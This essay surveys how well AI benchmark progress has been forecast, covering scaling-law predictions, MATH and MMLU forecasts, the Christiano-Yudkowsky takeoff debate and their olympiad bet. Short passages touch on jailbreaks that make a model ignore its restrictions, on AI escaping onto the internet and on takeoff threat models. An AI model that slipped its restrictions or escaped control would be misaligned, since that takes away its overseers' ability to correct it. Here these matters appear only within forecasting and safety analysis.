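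OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI reports that the predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

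This was a real forecast, but OpenAI made it under favourable conditions. The method only works on problems that smaller models solve at least once in many attempts, so it can't cover problems that only a much better model will solve. OpenAI also knew how it was training GPT-4 and how much computing power it was using, which outsiders did not. It said that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which models had done worse as they got larger until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI's account of these predictions doesn't mention MMLU, on which GPT-4 set a record.

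### Predicting one benchmark from others

Outsiders can avoid the need for secret training details by using a model's scores on other tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected results on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, for 77 models from 21 families. One factor, roughly a weighted average of the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three factors explained about 97%. To predict the error rate on a new test, they fitted

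logit(error rate) = β·*S* + α.

*S* lists the model's values for the three factors, β contains the weight of each factor for the new test, and α is a constant. Within a model family, the factors rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power, but some families reach higher values than others with the same computing power.

For most of their tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and then predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, they could often predict when scores would rise sharply, even from models that scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from computing power alone were much less accurate. For arithmetic, they used a lower cut-off because so many of the smaller models already scored almost perfectly.

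They also predicted how much written-out reasoning and majority voting, both used in Minerva, would improve models' scores on grade-school mathematics problems. As models improved, the gain from written-out reasoning grew more than the gain from voting.

Researchers can adjust a formula to fit results they already have, so Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and then tested them on 20 models released by September. They report that the predictions for the emergent tasks remained accurate, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the formulas.

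The method is poorly suited to a contest like Steinhardt's because it needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so the model must already exist. In September 2021, nobody outside DeepMind could have looked up Chinchilla's scores.

### Single tests and averages

Many individual tests don't follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

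Details of the set-up could change the results. On one question-answering test, the choice of text for measuring loss determined which of two training datasets looked better. Of ten tests that two research teams had both used, three showed clearly different trends in the two sets of results. On MMLU, one of the three, scores rose in both sets, but the curves had different shapes and different amounts of noise.

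The 39% figure somewhat understates what can be forecast. The authors counted sudden S-shaped gains as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, but Ruan and colleagues had some success predicting such curves. Still, the figure shows that a forecaster can't assume scores on a new benchmark will improve predictably.

Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 analysis by David Owen of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Owen could predict performance across the collection from computing power, but not performance on individual tasks. One would expect this if each task has its own quirks, because independent errors partly cancel in an average. MMLU, for example, averages scores from 57 subjects. If the forecast for each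 subject missed by 10 points independently, the forecast for the average would typically miss by only 1.3 points. However, a shared factor such as better training text can shift most subjects at once, and those errors would not cancel.

### Predicting the rest of a training run

Recent work has improved predictions for training runs that are already under way. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual fixed curve with a neural network trained on past runs. The network uses a model's scores from the first 20% of training, plus detailed measurements of its loss, to predict its scores on 66 tests over the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that converts loss into scores, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss.

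The network's uncertainty estimates were also quite accurate, with 77.6% of the outcomes falling within its 80% ranges. About nine-tenths of its improvement over the curve came from applying a more flexible model to the run's earlier scores, and only a tenth came from the loss measurements.

On MMLU the network missed by 2.0 points on average and the curve by 3.6, but scores varied so little that always guessing the average score from earlier runs would have missed by only 3.9. Most of the models had a billion parameters or fewer, and models of that size scored no better than chance on MMLU in the study by Wei and colleagues. The results therefore don't show that the network could have predicted a rise like the one from GPT-3 to Chinchilla.

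Predictions are less accurate for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 682 real training runs and tested how well language models and statistical methods could predict each run from its first 20%. A score of 0 means a prediction was no better than assuming that the last value would continue, and 1 means it was perfect. For loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. For reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

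Developers use reinforcement learning heavily to train reasoning models, so a scaling law that predicts only pretraining loss leaves out much of what now determines a model's mathematics score.

### Scoring a forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict the best scores on particular benchmarks at a future date, a task closer to Steinhardt's contest. They first compared six methods on 38 existing models, repeatedly fitting each method to older models and using it to predict newer ones.

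The typical error was 11.9 points when the researchers predicted scores directly from computing power, and 12.5 when they used only a model's release date. The errors were smaller when they used the release date to predict a measure of general ability, and then used that measure to predict the score. The typical error was 8.2 points when the measure came from other benchmarks, and 9.5 when it came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The researchers warn that they predicted scores only two months ahead in some of these tests.

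They chose the Chatbot Arena version because its ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the results at the end of 2025 and with AI Digest's survey, which covered nearly the same date.

| Benchmark | Formula, simple tools | Formula, best published tools | Survey median | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
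| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

"Tools" here means the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. The results in the last column are records, so it is fairer to compare them with the forecasts for the best published tools. Those forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The survey's median respondent made almost the same errors, so the formula did about as well as people who follow AI closely.

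On RE-Bench the formula did much worse than the survey. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that its forecast might be too low, because the available scores came from models tested with little effort to get their best performance. Their best guess was that models would match the human experts' score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models passed that score about a year before the best guess. The interval contained the outcome but gave little guidance because it spanned almost eight years.

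They had also warned that progress might be faster than the formula predicted, because nearly all their data came from models that predated reasoning models. Progress was faster on two of the three benchmarks. Release dates help predict scores well only while the past pace of improvement continues.

### Predicting what a new method will do

The contestants' hardest task on MATH was to judge the effect of methods that nobody had yet combined. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave language models a simpler version of this task. Each model saw a working program for a machine learning problem, its score and a proposed change, and predicted the new score. Across 269 changes, the best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change in score 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about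 half of the variation in the results.

All five models underestimated the largest effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations. A forecaster who can't tell exactly which ideas will work should predict moderate effects for most of them, so she will seem too cautious about whichever ones turn out best. The underestimates therefore aren't evidence of excessive caution, although they resemble the error of the 2021 forecasters. Judged from its predictions instead of the outcomes, Opus 5.5 was slightly too bold, since in the paper's figures each additional unit of predicted change went with only about 0.8 units of actual change.

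The same effect makes the 2021 median forecast on MATH look worse than it was, because people remember that question for its large result. The crowd's range was still too narrow.

### What a contestant could have known

In September 2021, a contestant could have used published scaling laws to predict that larger models would have lower loss, and could reasonably have expected lower loss to raise the average score across MMLU's 57 subjects. To predict the score for June 2022, she would have needed to know how much computing power DeepMind would use and how much its training would improve. For MATH, she would also have needed to foresee Minerva's training on mathematics.

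A laboratory knows far more about its own next model than outsiders do. If it keeps its training method fixed, it can use its smaller models to predict the loss of a model trained with ten thousand times as much computing power, and some scores of a model trained with a thousand times as much. Outsiders who forecast the record on a single benchmark a year ahead should expect to miss fairly often by 10 points or more, even with a good formula, and by much more if developers change their methods.

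## If AI progress is continuous, does that make it predictable?

If AI progress is continuous, forecasters can expect weaker systems to come before stronger ones, but they can't infer from continuity alone when either will arrive or how much time will separate them. In late 2021, while contestants waited for the first MATH and MMLU results, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how much gradual progress would let people foresee. Christiano had good reasons to expect few large jumps. Some of the benefits people hope for from gradual progress don't depend on accurate dates, but others depend on how fast progress is, which the benchmark forecasters got wrong.

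### Why expect few large jumps?

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's main prediction, that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

This is a prediction about the order of events. It would be correct whether the four-year doubling began in 2030 or 2130, so someone could be sure of it and still have no idea when AI would transform the economy.

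Christiano expects AI progress to be continuous because slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first and are already valuable. In a September 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he added that large jumps get much rarer as a technology grows from an innovation into an industry. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a sudden advance, but it had to get much better before it mattered economically, and by then aircraft were becoming an industry. He thought deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was already scaling up like an industry. He still put about a one-in-three chance on a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes suddenly from modest effects to overwhelming ones.

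The board game Go is an awkward case for Christiano. Go programs had improved by about one stone, a unit of handicap, each year from 1980 to 2015. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best human players, and its successor AlphaZero became far stronger. Christiano first put AlphaZero about six years ahead of the trend. He then recalculated using Elo ratings, on which Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. AlphaZero was some 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which is sixteen years of progress in about five. After making some allowance for extra computing power and inflated ratings, he settled on a best guess of ten years ahead. He explained the jump by saying that hardly anyone had invested in Go before.

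AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that jumps in technology worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare. It finds no convincing reason to expect them more often around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do roughly any intellectual work people do. One argument for a jump is that developers could copy the first AGI onto huge numbers of computers at once, but people can copy any software, and a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts still considers the question open.

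The underlying data come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Across its 38 trends, about 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps, worth at least a century of earlier progress. If that rate applied independently to each new data point, a trend with 50 of them would have about an even chance of containing at least one such jump. The true rate is probably lower, given how the group chose its trends. A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies.

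These findings are of limited help to forecasters because AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress. Minerva reached 50% on MATH nearly three years before the contest's forecasters expected any system to. Even if their forecasts had been the trend, that jump would have been too small to count as a discontinuity. A technology could have no discontinuities by this definition and still produce many five-year surprises.

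Some jumps were also followed by a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 1956, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft raised the airspeed record by as much as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Afterward, the record rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16.

### Who predicted it beforehand?

Yudkowsky replies that people can nearly always find a smooth build-up after the event. In a transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he gives the example of the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction. A reactor that was almost good enough existed an hour earlier, but that gave nobody any useful warning. He objects in the same way to the claim that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He says Christiano seems to take "before" to mean five years, when it could mean five days.

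He adds that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the ratio of each generation's size to the previous one's. An engineer can raise this factor smoothly from 0.999 to 1.001. Over 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would dwindle to about 45 at the first value but grow to about 22 billion at the second.

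Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on the debate, found the reactor analogy hard to apply to AI because neutrons can die out, whereas any AI that could keep improving itself would already be past the threshold. Christiano expected weaker AI to speed up research a little, then better AI to speed it up more, with no sharp boundary. The reactor example shows that a continuous cause can have discontinuous effects, but it isn't evidence that AI research contains such a threshold.

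In a comment thread that November, Yudkowsky and Christiano each asked the other for predictions. Yudkowsky told Christiano that it wasn't enough to be unsurprised by GPT-3 in retrospect, and that he should have said publicly beforehand that such a result wouldn't surprise him. Christiano had much the same complaint about Yudkowsky, who kept saying that AlphaGo and GPT-3 should have surprised people with Christiano's view. Christiano offered to bet on anything, but Yudkowsky replied that he mostly found the future hard to predict, so he had few confident forecasts to bet on.

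The same thread included a related argument about GPT-3. Matthew Barnett, who posted the MATH question on Metaculus that December, had charted language models' perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the earlier trend, and Barnett concluded that it had been relatively predictable.

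Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, objected that the chart's scores were the wrong thing to predict, because no one could have known from a particular Treebank score that models would become useful at that point. A forecaster could extend the line for years and still not know when a model would be able to break into a computer. Branwen asked who had said in 2018 how large a model would have to be to learn a new task from a few examples. Barnett couldn't name anyone, but said this was a far more specific question than whether a model would reach GPT-3's score.

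Another commenter restated Branwen's point as a claim that steady progress on the Treebank had produced sudden progress in the abilities people care about. Barnett called this thesis reasonable but raised several objections. He found it a bit suspicious that the abilities said to have jumped were hard to measure, while the quantity that improved smoothly was easy to measure. He agreed that nobody had predicted GPT-3's abilities, but argued that this would count against Christiano's view only if people who held it had predicted something else. He had also seen little evidence that most of these abilities had jumped over time, though he accepted that arithmetic might have.

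The commenter answered that arithmetic is easy to measure, and that GPT-3 had improved greatly at it with a single increase in size. The commenter also argued that knowing what a model of a given size could do would be extremely valuable, so if nobody was predicting it, it was probably too hard to predict.

MATH and MMLU help test Barnett's first objection. Performance on both is easy to measure, and the contestants forecast the scores directly rather than inferring them from perplexity. Their forecasts were still wrong, so difficulty of measurement can't be the whole reason that new abilities surprise people. MATH isn't clear evidence for Branwen's view either, because much of Minerva's gain came from extra training and voting. A forecaster could have failed to predict that gain without misjudging the effect of lower perplexity.

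### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement they could check. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picks problem 6.

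Alexander's essay gives the deadline as "before 2025", which would have reversed the result. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems, enough for silver. Google and OpenAI reached gold in July 2025, each scoring 35 out of 42 points (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). According to a comment on Christiano's post, the prediction market on the bet resolved "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

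Christiano had said that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for winning. Yudkowsky thought an AI winning gold was twice as likely as Christiano did, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the reader should have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano would have to win seven or eight similar bets to make up for losing this one.

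Even 2 to 1 is probably too much. Christiano admitted that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, and both thought gold was unlikely. One commenter suggested a factor closer to 1.05.

Christiano had explained in advance that the bet wouldn't test his expectation of smooth progress in crowded fields, because proving theorems by machine had attracted little investment. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate. But he accepted that losing would suggest his error bars were too narrow, and said it might raise his probability of a hard, or fast, takeoff from 30% to 50%.

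The result also depended on luck with the questions. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that a gold medal could mean very different things depending on which problems came up. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems that AI solved were rated 25 or lower, while AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so many problems rated that low. Christiano had worried that AI, with four chances, might win gold in an easy year. Problem 6, which AI didn't solve, was rated 50, and Christiano's rule would have picked it as the hardest.

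The olympiad results are more informative than the bet. AI reached silver in 2024, gold in 2025 and perfect scores in 2026. Weaker systems came before stronger ones, as Christiano's view implies, and he had said a silver medal wouldn't surprise him. But he had given gold by 2025 less than a one-in-twelve chance, and the superforecasters in the XPT later gave it an even lower one. Progress came in steps of about a year, but good forecasters still got the date of the gold medal wrong.

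### What could continuity offer besides dates?

AI Impacts studies jumps in progress partly because a large one could give a single group a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so great that nobody could resist that group. A jump could also make everything depend on how one system behaves when its developers first deploy it. The forecasting errors on MATH and MMLU provide little evidence about either danger, because forecasts can be far too low even when several developers advance together. The records on both tests had passed from Google to OpenAI by June 2023. Minerva put Google well ahead on MATH, but few laboratories were working on that test.

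Gradual progress would also let researchers study weaker systems before anyone builds stronger ones. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, ways of getting a language model to ignore its restrictions. Developers can find a jailbreak in one model and fix it in the next. In a fast takeoff, they might have to fix every jailbreak before release, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely.

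The history of MATH results supports the claim that weaker systems come first, but it also shows that outsiders may learn little from them unless somebody tests them and publishes the results. Neither the smaller versions of Minerva nor the OpenAI model that customers could already use changed the public record before Minerva was announced.

Another hope is that gradual progress would leave time to respond. Alexander describes how a slow takeoff would let people test AI systems slightly below human level and persuade governments to act. How much time they had would depend on the speed of progress, and the benchmark results are discouraging because AI systems reached scores on both MATH and MMLU more than a year before the crowd expected. A benchmark score isn't dangerous in itself, but anyone who had relied on those forecasts would have lost most of the time they were counting on.

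*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it. If so, it could be worth starting the takeoff sooner to make it slower. This trade makes sense only if people can judge roughly how long the takeoff will last, and the 2021 forecasts give some reason to doubt that they can.

MATH and MMLU provide the most direct evidence against expecting forecasters to predict accurately when AI will reach a given level. MMLU is the stronger example because its record rose more smoothly. But this evidence comes from only two related benchmarks and one group of forecasters. Steinhardt's ranges for the following year contained both results, so gradual progress may allow useful forecasts over short periods.

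### How a steady trend can outrun a safety plan

A gradual takeoff can still be over quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses researcher Tom Davidson's model of how AI might speed up its own development. Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them.

Suppose a government starts building an inspection system for AI when AI can do 20% of jobs, and wants it working before AI can do 60%. The system will take two and a half years to build. The government's advisers expect AI to take a little over seven years to go from 20% to 100%. If it instead takes Davidson's three years, they will have underestimated the pace by a factor of 2.4, the same as the 2021 crowd's error on MATH when measured in logits. For simplicity, assume that progress is linear.

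| Time since AI could do 20% of jobs | Share of jobs, as planned | Share of jobs, at Davidson's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31% | 47% |
| 1.5 years | 37% | 60% |
| 2.5 years | 48% | 87% |
| 3 years | 53% | 100% |

The advisers expect AI to be able to do 60% of jobs after 3.6 years, which would leave more than a year to spare. At Davidson's pace, AI reaches 60% in 18 months, so the inspectors start work a year late, when AI can do 87% of jobs. If officials also take six months to notice that AI has passed 20%, the inspectors start just as AI becomes able to do every job.

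This example has no sudden jumps, since the share of jobs never rises by more than about 2.2 percentage points in a month and weaker systems always come before stronger ones. A real path would probably be less even. Davidson expects AI to do more and more of the research, which would make the last stages the fastest.

### When does extrapolation work?

Many AI forecasts extrapolate from what AI can already do. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that this often works for tasks AI can do at some basic level, but works badly for tasks it can't do yet. A table of important AI abilities in a 2016 magazine article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng didn't list programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images.

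Erdil also criticises a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Roughly, the calculation assumes that language models could affect about 20% of tasks and that automation would be worth the cost on 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If costs on these tasks fall by 15%, productivity on them rises by about 17.6% (1/0.85 ≈ 1.176). Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a better version of current language models, but it leaves out everything that AI can't do today and might be able to do in ten years.

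For those tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which shows how much computing power is enough. Developers already have that much, so the missing piece is a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while developers had used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total. Erdil treats each power of ten between the developers' total and 10⁴⁵ as equally likely to be the one at which they find such an algorithm. If their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives them a 16% to 20% chance of finding it by then.

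Erdil starts with 20%, halves it to allow for errors in the model, and then says the true figure should be well above 10% because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The calculation is a good reason not to treat the abilities AI still lacks as impossible, but it is much too rough to predict when AI will gain them.

MATH and MMLU only partly fit Erdil's rule. In 2021, AI could barely do MATH but was well above chance on MMLU. As the rule implies, the forecasts for 2022 were much further off on MATH than on MMLU. Over longer periods, though, the crowd underestimated the pace of progress on both benchmarks by similar factors.

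Extrapolation also looks better when compared with human judgement, which is usually the alternative. Individual XPT participants did no better than a rule that extended past trends, and in July 2022 the same rule would have beaten Hypermind's forecast for MMLU. Barnett defended Christiano's view in similar terms, accepting that some measures jump and claiming only that past trends are a better guide than most alternatives. That is a much weaker claim than that progress is predictable. The forecasting record mostly supports it where there is a trend to extend, but MATH had no such trend in 2021.

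### Planning without a reliable date

Alexander argues that people who expect a slow takeoff should work on the capacity to steer governments and companies, because there will be time to use it. People who expect a fast takeoff should try to solve the technical problems in advance, because nobody will be able to learn by trial and error. He concludes that people should prepare for both, and worry about which is more likely only when they have to choose.

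A planner can also forecast a number well without foreseeing the consequences. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* gives examples from its author's own forecasts. The author expected Covid lockdowns to make a larger difference than they did, overlooking that many people would stay at home anyway once hospitals filled up. The author also didn't foresee that ChatGPT would lead so many more people to take AI's risks seriously. People had also debated how to stop an AI from escaping onto the internet, but companies soon connected their models to it themselves.

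One commenter noted that a 2015 paper by Sotala and Yampolskiy, and a later book chapter by Sotala, had anticipated part of this by discussing companies' financial reasons to deploy increasingly capable AI. Another reader replied that they had bought the book but never noticed the chapter. A prediction made in advance can later show who was right, but it only helps people prepare if they read it.

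The essay suggests writing out detailed scenarios and looking for parts that don't fit together, such as crowded hospitals and full restaurants. It also suggests deciding early which signs would show that a trend was changing.

In the inspection example, the government didn't have to predict a year because it waited for AI to reach a measured level of ability. It still had to guess how fast AI would improve so that it could start early enough to finish in time. At Davidson's pace, that meant starting a year before AI could do 20% of jobs. If officials can't tell whether they have three years or seven, they may pay for inspectors too early if they plan for three, or have none when they need them if they plan for seven. If they wrote the rules and trained the inspectors in advance, and the remaining work took only a year, they could wait for the 20% mark and still finish in time at either speed.
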